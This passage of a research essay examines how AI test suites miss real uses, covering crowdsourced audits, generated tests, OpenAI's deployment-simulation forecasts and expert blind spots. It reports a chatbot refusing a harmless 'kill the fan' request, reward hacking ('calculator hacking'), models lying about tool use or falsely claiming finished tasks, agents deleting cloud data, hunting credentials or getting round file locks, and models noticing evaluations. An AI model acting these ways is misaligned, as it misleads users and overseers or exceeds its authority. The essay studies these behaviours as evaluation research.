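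The researchers then retrained the model with 673 extra pictures, chosen to represent the most common suspected weaknesses. At almost every training set size, this improved the model more than adding 644 ordinary pictures of people with and without glasses. The reports therefore reflected real gaps in the training data. But they described only failures, so on their own they could not show how often the model failed. It might have classified many other people with clear frames correctly.

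The reports came from paid crowdworkers who were shown pictures that the researchers already knew the model had got wrong, not from people who had encountered the failures in use. The study therefore shows that lay people can explain known failures, but leaves open whether users would bring up uses that developers had overlooked. Cabrera and colleagues also found that the method suits only tasks where people can recognise an error, such as identifying glasses in a photo. A patient, by contrast, may not realise that a chatbot has misread a potassium level.

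Later work gives users a larger part. In *WeAudit* (2025), users explore prompts themselves and judge from their own experience whether the results are harmful. Communities can also define what counts as a failure. In *Kaleidoscope* (2023), Suresh, Shanmugam and colleagues asked ten Reddit users and three moderators to test automated moderation models on comments from forums they knew. Each participant found a few comments that illustrated a concern, and the Kaleidoscope tool retrieved similar ones from a set of 15,000. Participants chose the concerns and judged the comments themselves, but the retrieved comments included wording they had not thought of. For example, one participant collecting attacks on liberals noticed the abbreviation "SJW" (social justice warrior) in the results, searched for it, and found further kinds of attack.

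The same model could look good or bad depending on the forum. One participant found it flagged 98% of personal attacks but only 8% of comments about piracy. He doubted it would suit a film forum, where piracy mattered, but thought it might help another forum he moderated, where most removed comments were insults.

Suresh and colleagues also tested whether the model flagged political comments in a humour forum that forbids them. It missed 99% of 30,600 comments they generated from sentence templates and 86% of another 8,800 generated the same way. It missed 80% of a set of real comments they selected by the names of political figures, and 66% of the 272 real comments they gathered with Kaleidoscope. The last rate may be lower because political comments in that forum are often insulting, which makes them easier for the model to catch. Nobody measured the true rate, but the 272 real comments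 are probably a better guide to it than tens of thousands of artificial ones.

Because Kaleidoscope takes its examples from existing comments, participants struggled to test topics that those comments rarely covered. One wanted to test positive discussions of LGBT people in the humour forum, but the tool kept returning hostile comments. The study was small and qualitative, and it didn't measure whether community-made tests lead to better moderation.

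### More ideas per tester, but not always per team

A test suite's coverage depends on all the ideas its team has. Tools that help each tester can add much less to the total if they give everyone the same suggestions. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people using ChatGPT each produced more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike because the model proposed similar ones to different users.

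For instance, suppose five physicians each list ten uses, six that everyone lists and four that no one else does. Together they have 26 different uses. With a shared tool, each might list 15 uses, 14 that everyone lists and one that no one else does. Each physician's list is 50% longer, but the team's total falls from 26 uses to 19.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to provoke failures in a shopping chatbot for 12 minutes without help and for 12 minutes with AI assistants that suggested inputs, flagged failures and drafted reports. With help, the average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Students also tried more strategies (3.3 instead of 2.5 on average) and more product categories (3.1 instead of 2.5). They covered slightly more types of failure (2.6 instead of 2.4), but that difference could be due to chance.

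As a group, the unaided students had already tried every strategy and covered every type of failure. The assistants mainly led more students to try the rare strategies. At least four students tried each strategy with help, while only two had tried some of them without it. But the assistant that suggested inputs worked from a fixed list of 12 strategies and their typical failures, so the study was not well suited to testing whether a model can extend the list.

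In the survey afterwards, 24 students said the suggestions had led them to consider attacks they might not otherwise have imagined. Six described being anchored by the suggestions, including one who began to write prompts in a similar style. Students also left the assistants some of the judgement that people were supposed to exercise, submitting 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. They were beginners under time pressure, and experienced professionals might be more careful, but a physician with hundreds of drafts to review could easily do the same.

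Thinking independently before using a model may reduce the anchoring. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) cites research in which groups kept more original ideas when people did this. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people developed more diverse product ideas when the model asked them questions than when it made a one-shot suggestion. The clinic could apply both findings by having each physician write a list alone, then having a model ask what patients do between appointments or what documents they receive. This is a reasonable guess rather than an established method, because developing product ideas is different from writing tests.

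### Whether models omit the same uses as testers

A language model is trained on patient forums as well as medical textbooks, so it may suggest uses that no physician on the team has come across. But its suggestions come mostly from what people have written about, and they also depend on what it is asked and which documents it is given.

*STELLAR* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on known and unknown failures. It tested a system called NaviQA-II with automatically generated inputs, and an expert reviewed the nine types of failure that the tests revealed. Earlier testing had often found six of them, and a seventh had appeared in a different form. Only two were new, but that is still a useful result for a system that people had already tested.

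Generated tests can also vary the wording of a use that testers already know. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), an assistant that controls lights and air conditioning refused a request to "kill the fan", probably because it took the slang for malicious input. An expert judged the study's failure types realistic, though realistic failures can still be rare.

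Models also differ in what they suggest. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an Anthropic tool that writes test scenarios for a behaviour the researcher names. When the tool generated political questions, their slant depended strongly on which model wrote them. GPT-5 wrote largely neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models did. Using several models might therefore widen a list of test ideas, but each model favours some kinds of question over others.

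In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared generated questions with real ones for a chatbot at a Warsaw university. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions about their studies that they had recently needed answered. The researchers sorted both sets using the same categories.

| Kind of question | Share of students' questions | Share of generated questions |
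|---|---|---|
| Class schedule | 27.0% | 8.3% |
| Academic calendar | 7.5% | 0% |
| Internships | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Thesis procedures | 1.2% | 6.3% |

The model had generated no questions about the academic calendar, although official pages contained the answers to all the students' questions about it. If the survey reflects real traffic, a suite made from the generated questions would have an omitted share of at least 7.5%. Generating more questions would hardly have helped, because a random 165 of the generated questions covered 93% of the kinds in the full set, and the rest were mostly about additional documents.

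The generated questions also made the system look better than it was. The chatbot's search put the right page among its top five results for 82–90% of them, depending on the configuration, but for only 53–55% of the students' questions that a single page could answer. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) reports that generated questions made search look worse in another deployed system. Based on those questions, over 90% of queries would need extra help from a language model, but only 27.8% of real queries did.

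Kucia and Gawlik used the default settings and generated the questions from documents. They did not prompt the model to consider students' motives or circumstances, as Weaver's relations might have done, so a better method could have produced the missing calendar questions. Testing this would require comparing experts' lists, written with and without a model's suggestions, against what people ask the same product. None of these studies did that. Kucia and Gawlik discovered that the calendar questions were missing by asking students what they had needed to know.

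## The case for testing on recorded use

Once a chatbot has users, the team that runs it can look up records of what they asked it to do. Some evaluators would therefore draw test inputs at random from these records, called *observed usage*, instead of having experts or language models imagine them.

If the clinic in the earlier example drew a random sample of 1,000 recorded conversations, about 300 would be about lab results and 100 would be from people in crisis, even if no physician had thought of either use. On average, each use would have the same share of the sample as of real traffic, which removes the weighting error and the error from omission, leaving only sampling error. With a true failure rate of 8.1%, the 95% confidence interval would typically run from about 6.4% to 9.8%.

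For many harms, a model's typical behaviour also matters more than the worst behaviour a tester can provoke. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of an OpenAI safety report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he cares little whether someone can trick a model into making hateful statements, so long as it rarely makes them in practice. He welcomes that OpenAI is paying more attention to how its models behave on real traffic.

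But the recorded replies come from the old model. A new model has no recorded use until it is released, and by then users are already encountering its failures.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's answer is *deployment simulation*, in which a new model writes the next reply in recorded conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide it into five steps:

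1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the team does not yet track.
4. The team adds any important new kinds to its list, fixes a grading method for each kind, and counts how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
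5. After release, the team applies the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

In the notation used earlier, let p_old(u) be the share of a use in the current model's traffic, p_new(u) its share after the release, and f(u) the new model's failure rate on it. If the replay is faithful:

Forecast = Σ p_old(u) f(u)

Rate after release = Σ p_new(u) f(u)

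Evaluators who test on recorded use don't have to write down an assumed distribution, or even divide the traffic into kinds of use, but they still assume that people will use the new model much as they used the old one.

Williams and colleagues argue that coverage then depends largely on simulating enough conversations and auditing them with enough sensitivity to detect misbehaviour. For example, a use that makes up one conversation in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing in a random sample of 10,000, and is almost certain to appear in a sample of 100,000. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, adds that coverage can now grow with computing power instead of manual work. Failures too rare to appear in the sample still need targeted tests.

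It is harder to know how much the audit misses. For the GPT-5.4 release, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. A kind that occurred at that rate would appear about 20 times in their sample of 700,000 replies, and they assumed that the audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times. The audit found no new kinds, but this is reassuring only if the assumption is right.

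Someone also has to decide what counts as misbehaviour. Of the 20 categories the study tracked, eleven were harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe replies about self-harm, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task. If a chatbot misreads a patient's potassium level without any deception, the error fits none of them. The clinic could replay its own conversations to find such errors, but its physicians would first have to define them. Sampling recorded use replaces the experts' beliefs about what people ask, but evaluators still need experts to identify bad answers.

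### Forecasts for three releases

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with four releases of OpenAI's reasoning models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), and the users had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded some traffic, including business accounts and conversations with attached files. The researchers used each release's conversations to forecast how the next model would behave.

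The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts before release, then replaced them on April 20, 2026, after making the replay more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind to the results, but they were not made entirely before release.

The researchers compared the method with two alternatives. One was *Challenging Prompts*, a set of difficult prompts on which OpenAI already reported results, though only for nine of the harmful-content categories. The other was to assume that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

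Deployment simulation was better than Challenging Prompts at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in seven. For example, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35 to 20 cases per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The simulated rate also fell, from 26 to 14, but the failure rate on Challenging Prompts more than doubled.

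Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties, because every model had a failure rate of zero on the set's extremism prompts, which therefore could not indicate a direction. Without those three cases, deployment simulation got nine of ten directions right and Challenging Prompts got seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, Challenging Prompts got nine right and deployment simulation got eight. For GPT-5.4, the only release with blind forecasts, each method got seven of nine directions right, but deployment simulation was right on all four large changes and Challenging Prompts on only two.

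The forecasts of the rates themselves were often close. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecast that only ranked the kinds of misbehaviour correctly would also have a high correlation, because some kinds are always much more common than others.

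### Assuming that nothing will change

The researchers had also predicted that deployment simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than simply reusing GPT-5.2's. The results did not support this. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed outcome. For a forecast rate p and K cases of misbehaviour in N replies, the score is:

Loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

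A lower loss is better. Deployment simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66 in a one-sided test). Some of the forecasts were very good and others very bad, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Category | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
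| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A few categories largely determine the average. The simulation's large gain on lying about tools almost exactly offsets its large loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. The error on emotional reliance, which covers replies that encourage a harmful dependence on the chatbot, affected the score less but is still troubling. OpenAI had been working on this problem since the GPT-4o episode. The forecast was a slight fall, but the real rate rose to two and a half times its previous level.

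Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours reusing the old rates as predictions. Deployment simulation was closer than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This result is useful, but the split depends on the outcomes. A team can't know before release which categories will change, and reusing old rates is bound to do badly in categories selected because their rates changed.

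The statistical test against Challenging Prompts was more favourable, but the result depended on the version of the analysis. The advantage could easily have been due to chance with the forecasts from before release (p = 0.13), but it was clear with the April forecasts (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the team found an error that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. The researchers say the final result should not count as confirmation.

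These results support using deployment simulation to warn of large changes more than to measure precisely. OpenAI used it in much this way before releasing GPT-5.4. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes the simulated rates as mainly a check for worrying deterioration.

### Calculator hacking

The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched for something. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that scores well in training but is not what its developers wanted.

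Experts would be unlikely to write tests for a failure like this habit. It occurs in response to ordinary requests, and the answer may be correct, so a specialist who looked only at the answer could approve it. Reading old conversations would not have revealed it either, because earlier models did not do it. Someone had to give the new model ordinary requests and look at how it handled them.

Williams and colleagues report that their retrospective audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have found calculator hacking before release. This was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic across the releases they studied. They call the result limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. They also already knew about the behaviour, whereas a team auditing an unreleased model has to recognise a problem that nobody has described.

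The same method then failed to predict how common the habit would be in GPT-5.4. To find out why, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If the replay were perfect, this would reproduce the model's real rate, so any difference must come from the replay. Replaying GPT-5.2's conversations instead changes only the requests and their context, so the difference between the two replays measures the effect of the change in traffic. The full error is the product of the two:

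Forecast ÷ real rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations ÷ real rate)

The first two rates come from the replay. The errors can cancel out if one is too high and the other too low.

Most of the largest errors came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they say they have since fixed it.

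The traffic error matters more for the choice of tests, because it results from using past requests to represent future ones. It was fairly small here, so p_old was a reasonable substitute for p_new. However, these models followed one another within months, and the result does not extend to a product that people start using in new ways. Even under a single model, misbehaviour rates often varied more over time than between successive models. Changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this, but the researchers now think the most recent conversations may give better forecasts.

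### What the comparison with Challenging Prompts tested

Both sets of prompts behind the 12-to-7 result came from recorded use. OpenAI built Challenging Prompts around real conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The study therefore compared a random sample of real prompts with a sample selected for past failures. Because it did not test anyone's beliefs about what users ask, it does not show that recorded use is better than expert judgement.

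The result is a good illustration of the difference between finding faults and estimating a failure rate. GPT-5.2 failed on 7.7% of the Challenging Prompts about non-violent wrongdoing and GPT-5.4 on none. To turn such results into a forecast, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results of the three earlier models:

log(real rate) = α log(failure rate on Challenging Prompts) + β

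This method forecast 0.7 cases of non-violent wrongdoing per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 11.4, and deployment simulation had forecast 12.0. A model can evidently stop failing on the prompts that earlier models failed on and still fail on others. Three earlier models also provide very few points for estimating a line.

Williams and colleagues treat Challenging Prompts as a strong example of traditional testing because one might expect real prompts to predict failure rates in real use at least as well as handwritten ones. This is plausible, but they did not test it. In a fair test of experts' assumptions, physicians would write a test suite for a medical chatbot before launch and use it to forecast the rate of each kind of failure. Researchers would then compare those forecasts with forecasts from replayed conversations. The physicians might forecast common failures less accurately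 and dangerous ones more accurately.

### Whether the model can recognise a test

Even a test that covers the right uses can mislead if the model detects the test and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 99–100% of the items in traditional test sets. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions. The traditional sets included coding and mathematics benchmarks and scenarios designed to provoke deception, but no suite written by physicians or lawyers. Carefully worded expert questions may also be recognizable as tests.

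Replay is harder when the model is an *agent*, which acts through tools such as a file system or a web browser. One task can involve hundreds of actions whose results depend on the state of the outside world. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, so OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge comparing a simulated session with the real one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, and the figure rose to 49.5%, about what you'd expect from guessing.

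OpenAI has since used the method on newer models. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's sessions and 73 of Sol's. But it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

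In these replays, however, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in an evaluation 9.6% of the time, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mix of models, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models. OpenAI gives more weight to the comparison in which the judge mistook Astra's simulated sessions for real ones 42.6% of the time. The reduction in serious misbehaviour was also about the same when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model showed such awareness.

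OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation even when the task is real, and that models are getting better at noticing them. The company combines replay with fixed tests for known failures and AI agents that search for new ones, rather than relying on recorded use alone.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

Only the company that runs a model has records of the model's recent conversations. Outside evaluators need a substitute, and one candidate is WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to ChatGPT's older models if they agreed to have their conversations published.

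Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with real rates. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect deception. When the graders didn't have this reasoning, the average error for deception and other misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference could be due to chance.

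This is a good result given how old the conversations are and how the users were recruited. It suggests that a rough approximation of real use is enough to estimate the order of magnitude of many general chatbot failings. Such an approximation is less helpful to a clinic or law firm, which needs to know how a model handles requests that may be rare in a general collection.

In a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed WildChat with five OpenAI models and tracked 19 categories. The post covers more models than the paper, so their figures are not comparable. The forecasts again broadly followed the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. But in the six categories most closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times larger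 than in the rest.

This is probably because WildChat contains hardly any such work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3% contained only a greeting. Recorded use can therefore also omit some uses when the records come from another product or an earlier period. Calculator hacking, one of the six categories, was a partial exception. GPT-5.1 did it about as often in WildChat conversations as in real use, probably because even a short conversation can call for a calculation.

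### Agreement with invented scenarios

Sheahan and Carroll also compared recorded use with invented scenarios. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, has one language model test another. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes how the testing model receives a short instruction about what to investigate and builds a fictional situation around it over several turns. Version 2.0 came with 181 such instructions, which reflect their writers' ideas about what might go wrong and emphasize serious dangers such as deception and resistance to oversight.

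Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies. They used GPT-5.4 to flag replies that contained anything misaligned, and ranked the models by how often their replies were flagged. For the 11 models with published Petri results, this ranking was almost identical to Petri's, with a rank correlation of 0.973 and the same order in 53 of 55 pairs.

This is surprising, since WildChat consists largely of short, everyday conversations. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but do not know which is right. Everyday conversations may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also holds in high-stakes situations. Alternatively, ordinary faults such as made-up facts or excessive compliance may largely determine Petri's overall score, in which case both methods measure general quality and provide little evidence about serious dangers.

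The comparison has some weaknesses. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured its own company's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model barely changed the order, but this does not rule out such a bias. If newer models generally do better on both measures, that alone would also produce some of the agreement.

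Even taken at face value, the agreement does not mean that invented scenarios can replace recorded use. A model that fails less often than another at every use will rank higher under any distribution of uses, even a badly wrong one. The ranking can therefore be correct when the measured failure rates are far from those in real use. Petri's scenarios may be good enough for choosing between two models but not for estimating how many users will encounter a failure.

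The ranking of models can change with the choice of tests when the models have different weaknesses. Lim and Neo (2026) found such a case in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* by combining recorded and invented material. They took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection, cut each one off partway, and had a language model continue it towards one of three situations they had chosen. A judge compared these continuations with other real sessions and picked them as more realistic 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios that Petri built from scratch.

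Lim and Neo tested three recent models for overeagerness, meaning actions that go beyond what the user authorised. Each model was the worst in a different situation. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use a colleague's credentials, GPT-5.6 Terra to get around a file lock, and Kimi K3 to start making changes when the user only asked a question. If an evaluator had thought of only one of these situations, that choice would have determined which model they named as the most overeager. The real sessions made the tests more realistic, but Lim and Neo still chose the situations, so their results do not show how often each one arises in practice.

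## Why experts leave out uses, and how debugging compounds it

Lim and Neo chose three situations, the clinic's physicians chose two topics, and everything they didn't think of went untested. Anyone who writes tests leaves something out, but people disagree about whether professional knowledge makes the gaps smaller, makes no difference, or adds new ones. The clinic should recruit more physicians, or more experienced ones, if that knowledge makes the gaps smaller, but it should ask people who aren't physicians if physicians tend to overlook the same things because of their profession.

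Psychologists and software researchers have studied several possible reasons why experts leave out uses. Some affect anyone who works from a list or a written description, while others come from knowing a subject well or from meeting only certain people at work. Most of this research is older than today's chatbots, and none of its experiments involved test suites for AI models.

### Judging what a list leaves out

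A colleague reading the clinic's 500 tests might notice that something was missing. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) examined how well people notice such omissions. A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, with a branch for each type of cause. The study's tree showed why a car might fail to start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems.

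One group of students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw versions with three branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The instructions said that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. People who noticed the gaps should therefore have put the missing causes under "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the study with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report these results:

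| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | Share that belonged under "other" | Share they put there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The third column comes from the estimates of similar people who saw the full tree (93 students and 13 mechanics). The study therefore measured whether people were consistent, not whether they knew why cars fail to start. The students gave most of the missing share to causes still on the diagram. With the first three branches removed, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

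The mechanics moved 41% of the missing branches' share to "other", while the students who saw the same shortened tree moved only 16%. These figures suggest a larger difference than Slovic and colleagues convey when they describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. With so few mechanics, some of the difference may be due to chance. The mechanics still failed to account for more than half of what was missing.

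*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still put too little under "other". When people who knew less found it hard to think of further causes, they took this as a sign that few existed. People who knew more relied more on the causes they actually remembered. A novice who runs out of ideas for tests may therefore be quicker than an expert to conclude that the suite is complete.

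Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that the main cause of the error was *availability*, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belonged to made the error worse. They also tested whether the error arose because the students reasonably trusted whoever drew the diagram to have included the important causes. They varied how credible the story behind the diagram was, and found that credibility explained none of the error.

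Physicians make the same mistake in their own field. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. Half of them estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

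Redelmeier and colleagues also found that naming more diagnoses affected decisions. They told 148 medical students that many diagnoses were possible for a patient with fever and a headache. When they named five of these diagnoses, 32% of the students recommended a head scan, compared with 20% when they named only sinusitis. The study had no lay group, so it can't show whether medical training reduces the effect, but training does not eliminate it.

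In all these experiments, people judged a list that someone else had written, so the results don't explain why the clinic's physicians left out lab results. They do suggest why nobody noticed the omission afterwards. A reviewer who sees only tests about symptoms and medication will probably underestimate the share of uses that the tests leave out.

The way a list divides its contents also matters. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a cause seemed more important when they split it into two branches. According to Slovic and colleagues, people attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when it appeared as two branches instead of one. If the clinic filed its symptom tests under headaches, rashes and stomach pain, a reviewer might overestimate how often patients ask about symptoms.

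### Testing what the description covers

Software testers usually start from a specification, which describes what the program should do. A *positive test* checks that the program does what it should. Other tests challenge the program, for example with input it was not designed for. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 1993), a review of the researchers' own studies, reports that testers ran about four positive tests for every one that challenged the program.

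In two experiments reported in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994) found that testers tended to check only the functions the specification described. More expertise and a more complete specification each reduced this tendency, but only partly.

Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, found positive test bias under every condition they tried, and in some cases it was stronger when the program contained errors. After having testers think aloud, they concluded that the specification determined what the testers thought of checking. But according to the 1993 review, even skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one and still ran mostly positive tests.

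The same thing could happen at the clinic. If the project plan describes a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms and medication, the physicians may write excellent tests on those topics and none on other uses. Harder tests would not correct this, because a question about a rare drug interaction still fits the plan. The four-to-one ratio does not estimate the share of uses left out, because some tests that challenge a program use strange input that no real user would enter.

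Poon, Tse and colleagues (2010), in *Contributions of tester experience and a checklist guideline*, counted the input properties that people missed. They gave people the specifications of three commercial programs and asked which properties of the input would affect what each program does. For a program that approves sales on credit, one such property is the customer's credit limit. A tester who misses a property won't deliberately vary it in any test. They compared 16 practitioners, who had 8 to 20 years of experience developing and testing software, with students from an earlier study. Eight practitioners and 44 to 48 students worked on each program.

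| Program | Properties missed per student | Properties missed per practitioner |
|---|---|---|
| Approving credit sales (simplest) | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Approving card purchases and awarding points | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Scheduling airline meals (most complex) | 3.59 | 1.38 |

Experience helped most with the most complex program, where the students missed more than twice as many properties as the practitioners. With the simplest program, eight practitioners missed five properties between them, while 48 students missed one. Five omissions could come from one or two careless people, so this is weak evidence that experience does harm. The practitioners' advantage on the complex program is more convincing, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to be novices or experts.

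However, the specifications contained everything the participants needed to find. The study therefore shows that experienced testers are better at extracting what matters from a complicated document, but not that they are better at thinking of a use that no document mentions. Their experience was also in software, whereas a physician's is in medicine.

### Misjudging people who know less

So far, expertise has mostly reduced the errors. The *curse of knowledge* increases them, because people who know something find it harder to judge what others know or can do without that knowledge. In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, for example, people studied trivia questions and estimated how many novices would know the answers. The paper notes that people's own knowledge consistently distorts such estimates.

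People also fail to recognise when their knowledge makes them worse at predicting what others will do. *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) reports three experiments in which participants predicted how well uninformed people would perform. Participants valued more information even when it reduced their earnings from the task. A clinic could make a similar mistake by assuming that its most knowledgeable physician is the best judge of what patients will ask.

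More expertise can make the error larger. OpenSesame, a training company, describes an experiment by Pamela Hinds in which people predicted how long a beginner would take to learn simple mobile phone tasks, such as saving and erasing a voicemail. The more expert the people were, the more they underestimated the time.

Education researchers have found a related problem in teachers, which they call the *expert blind spot*. *Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) describes a study in which 105 teachers ranked mathematics problems by how hard students would find them. Some problems were equations, and others expressed similar mathematics in words. Students who had completed a year of algebra solved fewer than 30% of the equations but more than 50% of the problems in words.

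The high-school teachers expected the opposite. They reasoned that equations were "pure math", whereas students would first have to translate a word problem into an equation. Their ranking had a correlation of zero with the students' results. The ranking by middle-school teachers, who had studied less mathematics at university, had a correlation of 0.73.

The two groups also taught students of different ages, so their knowledge of mathematics may not explain the whole difference. *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* provides better evidence on this point because its 48 participants were still training to teach. Those with more advanced mathematics education were more likely to believe that students must master equations before they can solve word problems. This was true across training programmes and teaching plans.

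Knowing a subject well doesn't always lead to this mistake. Nathan and colleagues describe a study by Grossman of six English teachers who all knew literature well, three of whom had also trained as teachers. For an imaginary class of 14- and 15-year-olds, the trained teachers chose 78% of the readings from literature for adolescents, while the others chose 72% from the literary canon. Six people are too few to prove a general rule, but the difference suggests that learning about the audience can counteract the blind spot. This is a reason for the clinic to include a nurse who answers patients' phone calls, even if a specialist knows more medicine.

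These studies concern how hard people will find a task, what they know, or what suits them, not what experts think other people would want to do. Experts may plausibly omit uses for the same reason, but these studies don't show that. A physician may never think to test whether the chatbot explains that a "positive" test result can be bad news, because physicians have known this since medical school. If the blind spot affects test suites, the missing tests should include many elementary questions.

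### Meeting only some of the people with questions

Experts can also leave out uses when their judgement is sound, because their work gives them an unrepresentative sample of people. A clinician sees people who have made an appointment and come in, but a chatbot also receives questions from people who would never see a doctor about them.

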